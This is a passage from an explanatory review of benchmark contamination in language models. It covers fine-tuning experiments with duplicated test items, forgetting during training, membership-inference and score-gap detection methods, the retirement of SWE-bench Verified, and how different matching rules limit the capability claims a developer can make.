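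A model that has only memorized answers should improve only on the seen items. If it improves on both the seen and unseen halves but not on the control, the researchers call this shallow generalization. If the control score rises too, the model has learned something useful beyond the benchmark. Yang and colleagues' 2023 experiments with reworded test questions had no unseen half, so they can't distinguish these outcomes.

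For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote five rewordings of each task and five alternative programs with a comment above every line of code. For the ZebraLogic puzzles, the researchers reworded the text, shuffled the clues and swapped categories, such as shapes for colors. MuSR's murder mysteries are generated from outlines of facts about two suspects. The researchers could therefore generate a new story from the same outline, or change the facts about the innocent suspect first. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the step-by-step answers that the model trained on.

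The table shows the change in score in percentage points. "Similar texts" are the non-duplicate training texts whose embeddings are closest to those of the test items.

| Benchmark (score before) | Fine-tuning data | Seen items | Unseen items | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0%) | Exact duplicates | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| | New story, same facts | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| | New story, innocent suspect's facts changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
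| | Similar texts | – | +2.6 | −3.2 |
| MBPP (46.4%) | Exact duplicates | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| | Similar texts | – | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9%) | Exact duplicates | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| | Reworded | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| | Reworded, shuffled and swapped | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| | Similar texts | – | −14.0 | – |

On MuSR, a copy of the test story helped no more than copies of other stories, so memory of particular stories added almost nothing. The student model seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery from Claude's worked answers, and it finished just below Claude's own score of 91.6%. In a shorter run, the student reached 86–87% with Claude as its teacher but only 81–83% with GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%.

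The clearest sign of memorized items is on MBPP, where exact duplicates helped the seen half far more than the unseen half. Semantic duplicates helped both halves about equally and raised the score on HumanEval, the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%, possibly because a model learns more from several different programs with comments than from one program repeated. The standard error on each half is about 3.4 points, so chance could account for much of the 7.2-point gain on unseen items.

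Training on semantic duplicates barely raised the ZebraLogic score, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered it. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and Claude's answers too different from the test. Training on the similar texts lowered the score to 22.9%. Most of those texts were also logic puzzles, but far easier ones.

### Weak controls and earlier exposure

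The evidence that these gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The control for MuSR is TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scores 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A model that can barely do the control task may show no progress on it even if its reasoning has improved. The control for ZebraLogic is ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and there is no obvious reason why practice with logic puzzles would help with those. Only MBPP has a closely related control that the model can do, and the gain from semantic duplicates carried over to it.

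Olmo 3 had also been exposed to many of the "unseen" MBPP and ZebraLogic items before the experiment began. Its training data already contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP test problem and exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles. The measured gains are probably too small, because the starting scores may already include part of the benefit. Only MuSR had no duplicates in the data the researchers searched.

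Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that similarity of topic alone doesn't explain the gains. This doesn't rule out an effect from closer similarity, because even the texts closest to MuSR's stories didn't resemble a MuSR problem. The unseen half is a better test of similarity, because every training story was a different mystery from the ones in that half. Training on those stories raised the score on the unseen half by more than 20 points, so the gain doesn't require duplicates of the test items.

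### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

Fine-tuning only on duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a mixture. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR stories. Each story had 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples, which they estimated to be the natural rate for an MBPP problem. They trained three base models (models with pretraining only) on this mixture for ten passes. The table shows the scores after the last pass.

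| Model | Items | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on unseen items by 10 to 11 points over clean training in all three models, and each difference is statistically significant. The two Qwen models learned the exact copies almost perfectly, yet scores on unseen items didn't differ significantly between training on exact duplicates and training on semantic ones.

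Olmo 3's gain is the least certain. After five passes, duplicates made no difference on unseen items. More than half of the final gap arose because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and all three models started at 50–55%. Part of their gain may have come from learning the basics of the task, which a stronger model would already know.

The models may also have had more exposure to duplicates than they would in real training. Each seen story had four versions, and the models trained on each version ten times, for a total of 40 exposures. The duplicates made up 5% of the data, about 100 times the share of paraphrased benchmark questions in the Soofi S mixture. The estimate of 4 in 10,000 comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are far more common than murder mysteries. Across the roughly 350 million texts in the search,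 that rate would mean 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP problem, which seems like a lot even for easy exercises.

### Removing similar exercises

In a removal experiment, researchers remove texts that match test items from the training data and retrain the model. An early example concerns phi-1, a small programming model from Microsoft. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, fine-tuned it on 879,500 short Python exercises written by GPT-3.5. Its HumanEval score rose from 29% to 50.6%, which raised the suspicion that some exercises resembled the test.

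"Textbooks Are All You Need" used embeddings and syntax trees to find training exercises similar to HumanEval problems, then retrained phi-1 without them. The strictest definition of a match removed 42,500 exercises, and the loosest removed 354,000, or 40% of the total. The table shows the HumanEval scores under each of these two definitions, with separate scores for the problems that had a match. StarCoder is a larger model that didn't train on these exercises.

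| Exercises removed | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 71 with a match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| | 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 354,000 | 116 with a match | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| | 48 without | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |

In the first pair of rows, phi-1 did 55 points better on problems with a match. Part of that gap exists because problems that resemble common exercises are easier, and StarCoder also did 29 points better on them. Retraining phi-1 without the matching training data gives a fairer measure of exposure, and it lowered the model's score on the problems with a match by only about 7 points.

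Even without the 40% of exercises closest to HumanEval, phi-1 scored 45.1% overall, so it kept about three quarters of its gain from fine-tuning. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, doesn't explain the improvement. But the remaining 525,500 exercises had the same form as HumanEval problems, a short description of a Python function for the model to complete, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice with the format.

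A separate team also wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Fine-tuning raised phi-1's grade from 37% to 52%, so some of what it learned carried over to new problems. But StarCoder got 51%, and it was 17 points behind phi-1 on HumanEval in the same comparison. The grades include partial credit, so the two scales differ, but phi-1's large lead may have been specific to HumanEval.

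### Repetition and forgetting

The effect of an exact copy depends on how often the model sees it and how much other text the model sees afterward. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random points in the data. They held out 10,000 other questions for comparison. The models in this table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed compute budget.

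| Copies of each question | 124 million parameters | 774 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 49.2% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| 12 | 56.9% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 144 | 96.5% | 96.1% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points to the smallest model's score and over 15 to the largest model's. Bordt and colleagues suggest that a single copy could add up to 3 points under these conditions.

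Copies raise scores less when a model trains on far more text per parameter, as many developers' models now do. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the table's amount of training and nothing measurable at 15 times the table's amount. In another run, the model saw all the copies early, and after about 100 more tokens of training per parameter, even 144 copies no longer made a difference. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that the effect grows with repetition and fades with further training.

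The gain from training on test questions also faded in a larger model, OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Four copies of each question raised its scores by an average of 17 points across four benchmarks. After 13% of its remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. The direct contribution of an early update therefore shrinks too. By a later step, the fraction left is

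w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

Here λ is the weight decay, T is the number of steps since the update, and γ₁ to γ_T are the learning rates (which set the size of each update) at those steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of the contribution, and after 100,000 steps only about 5% remains. The models in the experiments forgot faster than this. Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data and OLMo-7B the first 40%. They call the method a heuristic because early data can also influence a model by steering its later training.

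An auditor can't assume that forgetting will always cancel the effect of contamination. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, forgetting stopped before the effect reached zero. Copies of test items spread evenly through training had a larger effect than copies bunched near the beginning or the end. Common exercises like those in MBPP occur in every stage of Olmo 3's training data, so a model could keep relearning them. A model also has no later training to make it forget what it saw in the last stage.

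Near-copies also count as repetitions. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten versions of each of 100 made-up passages into books and fine-tuned a small model on them. They measured memorization by how well an outsider could tell these passages from ones the model hadn't seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the model saw | Memorization score |
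|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten copies, 32 of about 100 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Ten copies, 4 of about 100 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

The near-copies with four tokens replaced kept about 90% of the extra memorization that comes from repetition. A filter that removes repeated runs of 50 tokens will miss them if the replacements are spread out. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* reports that near-copies with 10% of their text changed keep 60–80% of the effect. An auditor who counts only exact copies will therefore underestimate how often a model has in effect seen a question. But these experiments measure whether a model recognizes a passage, and a model can recognize a question without being able to answer it.

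### Exposure during reinforcement learning

There is much less evidence about exposure during reinforcement learning. *LaRA* (2026) calls contamination at this stage underexplored, and studies how to detect it rather than how much it raises scores. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) also studies detection rather than score gains, and built its own test cases because no benchmark isolated this kind of exposure.

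Olmo 3 is a case of accidental exposure. Its ZebraLogic score was 18% after fine-tuning on example answers, 28.4% after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found ZebraLogic puzzles in the reinforcement learning data but none in the preference data. They think the final 4.5 points are probably due to training on the test puzzles. If so, and if only the leaked half of the puzzles improved, the score on that half rose by about 9 points. But the overall score had risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage without any leaked puzzles, so the final gain could also be ordinary progress.

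*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on test questions and then went through 280 more steps of reinforcement learning. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 20.5% to 28.8%, while the signs of its earlier exposure nearly disappeared. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much a model that hadn't seen the questions would have gained from the same steps.

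### Training on the test task

Training can raise a benchmark score even when the training data contains nothing close to a test item. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models.

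They tested 56 base models and fitted this formula:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, r is the score from guessing, and ε is random noise. The constant c is the point where scores start to rise above r, and α is how steeply they rise after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead for the same amount of computation. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. It fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks after every model was fine-tuned on the same practice data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K.

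Leaked test questions could also have produced the original lead, so the researchers changed the format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a model normally rates each possible answer without seeing the others, and newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The lead on MMLU nearly vanished when they removed the list. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions, since memorized facts should have helped in both formats. A memorized option letter would help only with the list, so the comparison doesn't rule out every kind of leak.

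Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them. This makes the ranking fairer, but it doesn't show what a model could do on a kind of task it had never practiced.

### Gains on items that no rule flags

Any audit that relies on a clean subset assumes that a training text affects only the items it matches. The MuSR results contradict this. Suppose an auditor examines the model that trained on exact copies of half the benchmark, and flags every one of those copies correctly. The model scores 87.6% on the whole benchmark and 87.3% on the clean subset. The estimated performance gain, which Singh and colleagues use to judge matching rules, is

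87.6% − 87.3% = 0.3 points

The model scored 66.0% before it saw the copies, so the clean subset's score had risen by 21.3 points. The auditor would miss this rise and conclude that exposure hardly mattered.

The same problem affects experiments that compare leaked questions with held-out ones. Bordt and colleagues say their method requires that training on one question not affect the score on another, so they removed near-duplicates within the benchmarks. If training on the leaked questions helped with all questions of that type, it would raise the scores on both sets, and the difference between them would not include that shared gain.

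The widest definition in *When Benchmarks Leak* counts any training text of the same kind as the test. Under that definition, one murder mystery in the training data would flag all 250 MuSR items, leaving no clean subset to score. A developer who deleted every duplicate of every MuSR story before training could still get much of the gain from other mysteries with worked answers.

If a model solves 87% of unseen murder mysteries of this type, its developer can fairly claim that it can solve this type of mystery. But MuSR is meant to test multistep reasoning, and the same training did not change the score on TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each main benchmark alongside a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

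## Inferring exposure from the model's answers

Searching for matches requires the training data, which the developers of most leading models keep private, so outsiders have to test the model itself. Some tests need only its written answers, while others need the probability it assigns to each token of a text, which many commercial services don't provide.

Each of these tests has a built-in matching rule, though it is rarely stated, because the test is sensitive to only some kinds of exposure. Tests of string memory check whether the model recognizes an item's wording. Score-gap tests check whether the model scores higher on a benchmark than on similar questions.

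### Completing a cut-off item

A completion test gives the model the start of a text and checks whether it writes the rest. For the ducks question, a tester might stop after "She eats three for breakfast every morning and bakes" and see whether the model continues with "muffins for her friends every day with four".

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict version. The model is given the first 25 tokens of a 50-token passage, always picks the most likely next token, and passes only if it produces the other 25 exactly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a looser version, which scores the model's attempts by the n-grams they share with the real ending. This version needs only the model's text output, so it works on closed models, though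 newer ones such as GPT-4o were harder to test. Both versions build in much the same rule as a developer's n-gram filter, that the training text must share long runs of words with the item.

Liu and colleagues checked whether passing such a test proves that the passage was in the training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected every document opening that a model completed exactly, which came to 151,598 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

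After the researchers deleted only exact 50-token matches from the training data, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. After they deleted everything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed about 1%. The original data contained a near copy of each still-completed passage that the researchers looked up. The passages that the models could still complete after the five-token filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

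A model's ability to complete a test item is therefore good evidence that it saw something very close to the item in training, unless the ending is easy to guess. It doesn't show that the item counts as present in the training data under any particular n-gram rule. A developer could truthfully report that the training data shares no 50-token run with a passage the model can recite.

Someone could also cause this deliberately. Liu and colleagues took recent texts, such as a blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. Even a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce one of the originals after fine-tuning on copies in which about half the tokens were random.

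### Unusually high token probabilities

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the text it trains on. The simplest test for this averages the log probability of every token in a text. Min-K% Prob, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* by Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), uses only the least likely tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)), summed over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability

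E is the number of tokens in the sum. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model gives a very low probability, while a text from the training data should contain fewer. Shi and colleagues set k to 20, so for the ducks question the test would use about ten of the 52 words. If the average is above a chosen threshold, the test counts the text as seen.

Researchers usually rate such tests by AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Shi and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles about older events, which were probably in the training data, with articles about events after the start of 2023, which couldn't have been. Across five models, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on the original articles and 0.71 on versions reworded by ChatGPT.

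In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found a problem with comparing old and new articles, even though that test appears to catch paraphrases. They tested Pythia models, whose training data is public, with unseen texts chosen in different ways. The table shows the AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia.

| Unseen texts | Average log probability | Min-K% |
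|---|---|---|
| From the same period as the training texts | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| From August 2023 or later | 0.680 | 0.719 |
| Same period, but with little wording in common with the training data | 0.666 | 0.644 |

When the dates matched, the tests barely beat guessing. The higher scores for newer articles probably come from new topics and vocabulary. A reworded article still describes the same old event, which would explain why rewording hardly affected Shi and colleagues' results. Rewording made more difference in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), where, for passages of 32 tokens, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.62 on the originals and 0.58 on paraphrases.

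Duan and colleagues also argue that the line between seen and unseen text is blurred, because much of an unseen text can still appear in the training data in pieces. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in an unseen Wikipedia text also occur in the training data, as do 76.9% of those in unseen code from GitHub.

Conversely, a test can miss texts that are nearly identical to training texts. The researchers applied the average-probability test with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unseen texts. When they replaced one token of a training text with a random one, the test flagged none of the altered texts. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, it flagged 2–3%. The test therefore flagged texts with nearly all the content of a training text less often than texts the model had never seen. One cause is that an out-of-place word has a low probability in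 any text, which lowers the average.

Methods that use more compute help somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models to estimate how likely each text should be, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models, but only when the tester pools evidence from many documents.

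### A benchmark's published order

Pooling suits benchmarks because they come as whole files. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions to test for exposure. If the order in the published file is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file is no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. If a tester shuffles the questions 99 times, the chance that an unexposed model gives the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffled versions is 1 in 100.

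To get stronger evidence without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues divide the file into about 50 blocks of neighboring questions. For each block i, they calculate

s_i = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

They then test whether the average of these differences is above zero. If the order is arbitrary, the tester knows the method's false positive rate, which isn't the case with completion tests or Min-K%.

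Researchers tested the method by putting benchmarks into the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The method missed all three benchmarks that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16 to 0.48. A p-value here is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the model had not seen the benchmark. For benchmarks that appeared ten times, the p-values were below one in ten billion. The method became reliable when a benchmark appeared about four times.

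This method counts test questions as seen only if the model saw a run of them several times, word for word and in the published order. It misses a blog post that contains just the ducks question, or a benchmark that the developer shuffled before training, because neither preserves the order. The method also fails if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example because the questions are numbered. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files have a non-arbitrary order.

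Tests of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and three older models found little evidence of exposure. For GSM8K, the p-values were all above 0.5. These results make it unlikely that the training data contained many copies of the GSM8K file, but they don't show whether it contained paraphrases of the questions.

### Why tests of string memory miss paraphrases

Completion, Min-K% and the order test can all miss a paraphrased test item, because they measure how training changed the probability of particular words. Training on "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" makes "produce" more likely after "ducks" and the test item's word, "lay", less likely. The model can still learn from the paraphrase that the answer is $18. A developer's n-gram filter also depends on exact wording, so a paraphrase that gets past the filter will probably get past an outsider's test too.

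Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models on benchmark questions, 46 on the original wording and 15 on rewordings. Their published percentages imply that Min-K% detected 39 of the 46 but only 4 of the 15. Those were ideal conditions for Min-K%, because the researchers set its thresholds using questions they knew the models hadn't seen. The only string-memory test that didn't need such questions detected 10 of the 46 and none of the 15. ConStat, their own test, detected 60 of the 61 when it compared scores on the original benchmark with scores on new questions of the same kind.

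### Freshly written questions

A score-gap test compares scores on old and new questions without considering their wording. The best-known example uses GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems that people wrote to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' scores on both sets.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
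| Xwin-Math 7B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 10.1 points |
| Phi-2 | 56.9% | 49.5% | 7.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.8% | 53.0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.8% | 51.6% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 41.9% | 40.9% | 1.0 |

The paper concludes that some model families, including Mistral and Phi, had overfitted to GSM8K, while other models showed little or no sign of it. With roughly a thousand questions in each set, chance can produce a gap of about 4 points, so the gaps in the last two rows could be due to chance.

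However, all of the roughly 25 models listed with GSM8K scores of 40–70% did worse on GSM1k. Either they all had some advantage on the GSM8K questions, or the GSM1k questions are slightly harder. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that GSM1k has no statistical test and that small differences between the two sets could explain part of the gaps. Comparing models with each other is safer, because a harder test should lower most scores by similar amounts. That comparison makes Xwin-Math's gap suspicious, but not Llama 2's.

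### ConStat's comparison with other models

ConStat makes this comparison between models systematic by predicting a model's benchmark score from its score on a reference benchmark. It repeats the calculation many times with random selections of the models and questions to test whether chance could explain a score above the prediction.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what counts as already seen. Comparing a model's score on the original questions with its score on reworded versions detects only memory of the wording, while comparing it with the score on new questions of the same kind also detects exposure to paraphrases.

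Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models and about 1,000 new questions per benchmark, written by GPT-4 Turbo. None of the reference models did significantly better on the original questions than on reworded ones. Mistral 7B had an unexplained advantage of 8.3 points on GSM8K over the new questions, and Llama 3 70B had one of 7.6 points on ARC-Challenge. Testing with only reworded questions would not have flagged either model.

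An advantage like this can have more than one cause. The three best 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard had advantages of about 7 points on GSM8K. With thousands of entries, some will lead partly because their makers kept whichever version scored best, even if no question leaked. The method also compares the models with each other, so it can't detect a leak that helped all of them equally.

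A model can also have seen test items without scoring noticeably higher on them than on new ones. Training Olmo 3 on copies of half the MuSR mysteries raised its scores on both halves almost equally, so a comparison with new mysteries would have shown almost no gap.

### Adding an example before the question

CoDeC, from *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* by Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), might have caught that case. It measures a gap in probability instead of a gap in correct answers. The tester takes the average log probability of a benchmark item, then puts another item from the same benchmark in front of it and measures again. The contamination score is the share of items that became less likely:

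S = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / N

Δ(x) is the log probability of item x with the example minus its log probability without the example, and N is the number of items. If the model hasn't seen the benchmark, an example helps it predict the style and format of the next item. A model that trained on the benchmark gains little from the example, which can also disrupt its recall. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning of exposure and scores below 60% as no evidence of it.

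In a test on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets the models had seen from datasets they hadn't with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the training data and often of a different type, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between old and new Wikipedia articles. A better test is to measure the same model before and after it trains on a new dataset. Its CoDeC score for that dataset rose above 90% every time.

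Of these tests, CoDeC has by far the broadest implicit definition of "seen". A model fine-tuned on MMLU questions also had a high CoDeC score for MMLU questions it hadn't seen. Training on GSM8K's official training set, which most people don't count as a leak, would probably raise the score for its test set in the same way. Zawalski and colleagues therefore say that a high score doesn't prove that the benchmark was in the training data. A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to exposure. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its chat training had made it bad at predicting ordinary text.

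### The end of SWE-bench Verified at OpenAI

The best-documented use of such probing on closed models is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026). SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a bug report or feature request and the code as it was before the fix, and the model's change must pass tests the model can't see. For the Verified version, released in August 2024, expert engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark.

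OpenAI first saw signs of exposure in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are Django version numbers. If all 31 successes came from memory, memory would account for 6.2 points of the model's score.

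OpenAI then had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the tests and the official fix, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A model judge rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

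| Model | What it received | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | A task ID and part of the title | The file, the method and the new check, `if username is None or password is None` |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A task ID and a description of the change | The file, the method, a code comment word for word and the four lines that the fix removed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Only a task ID | The gist of the task and the whole fix, with line numbers |

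The Gemini example is the most convincing because the question contained nothing that could help the model work out the fix. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because the part of the title the model received already says that the method "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which reveals half of the check.

OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so the examples don't show how much the scores were inflated. They also don't show that the models trained on SWE-bench itself. The official fixes are part of the projects' public history, and the number in each task ID is the number of the original code change on GitHub. A model could have learned both from Django's repository, which an AI developer is unlikely to want to exclude from its training data. Under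 this probe, a task counts as seen if the model can connect it to its fix, whatever the source.

Faulty tests made this knowledge more valuable. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task, for instance, rejects any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had various faults.

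If nobody could solve those 82 tasks from the description alone, a model that hadn't seen them in training could score at most 83.6%. Near that limit, a model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can outscore one that hasn't but is better at programming. OpenAI went further and said that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure in training. That is plausible for the last few points, but OpenAI didn't report scores with and without the suspect tasks. When Anthropic made such a comparison for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's lead over an older model shrank by only a few points.

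OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of exposure on those tasks in its probe, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

That recommendation lasted less than five months. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. OpenAI also audited the new benchmark, found roughly 30% of those tasks broken, and withdrew its recommendation on July 8, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). A separate audit of the whole set, included in the LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests require exact class names that the model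 would have to guess or remember.

If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored 80.3% without guessing or remembering such details. But Hyrax notes that the faults distort successes as well as failures, so some of the broken tests may have accepted wrong solutions. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

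## What each matching rule lets a developer claim

A developer who publishes a benchmark score usually wants to make a claim about what the model can do. That claim determines which training texts matter, and so which matching rule to use in the audit.

| Claim | Training texts that undermine it | Rule needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The answers were not copied" | The test item and its answer, word for word | String |
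| "It solves new questions of this kind" | Also rewordings, translations and versions with new numbers | Paraphrase and template |
| "It works out methods it wasn't shown" | Also different problems that the same method solves | Computation |

### Rules that are too weak or too strict

A developer who has searched only for matching strings can make the first claim but not the other two. Even the first needs careful wording. Yao and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on MMLU questions in Spanish, and it learned many of the answers to the English test without copying any of the English text.

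The second claim fails if the audit checks only for matching strings. A ten-word filter would have missed the reworded GSM8K questions that Yang and colleagues used to train Llama 2, and the trained model's score is very weak evidence of how it would do on new arithmetic problems.

A paraphrase rule is too weak to support the third claim. Most of the CodeForces matches that Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed in Olmo 3's training data were different problems with the same algorithm. An auditor who looked only for rewordings would not count these matches, and the developer could then claim that the model had invented an algorithm that was already in its training data.

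A rule that is too strict excludes evidence for true claims. The computation rule flags every MBPP problem for Olmo 3, which leaves no MBPP problems to support even the modest claim that the model can write routine Python functions. But fine-tuning on alternative solutions to MBPP problems also raised the model's score on HumanEval, so an auditor who treated all that training as a leak would dismiss a real ability.

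Choosing a matching rule is harder when nobody has said what the benchmark measures. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about the ability being tested. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

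An audit also can't support a claim about more than the benchmark measures. *Measuring what Matters* uses GSM8K as a worked example and calls it generally valid for school mathematics, but asks for more clarity when people extend the results to "logical reasoning". A model could solve 1,000 arithmetic problems that are new under all three rules and still be bad at logic puzzles. To claim that it reasons well in general, the developer needs other benchmarks.

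### A score of 80% under three rules

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model scores 80%, averaged over several attempts. An auditor checks the training data under each of the three rules.

| Rule | Items flagged | Score on flagged items | Score on the clean subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | 50 | 95% | 79.2% |
| Paraphrase | 300 | 90% | 75.7% |
| Computation | 1,000 | 80% | No items left |

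The score on the clean subset is

s_clean = (s − f × a) / (1 − f)

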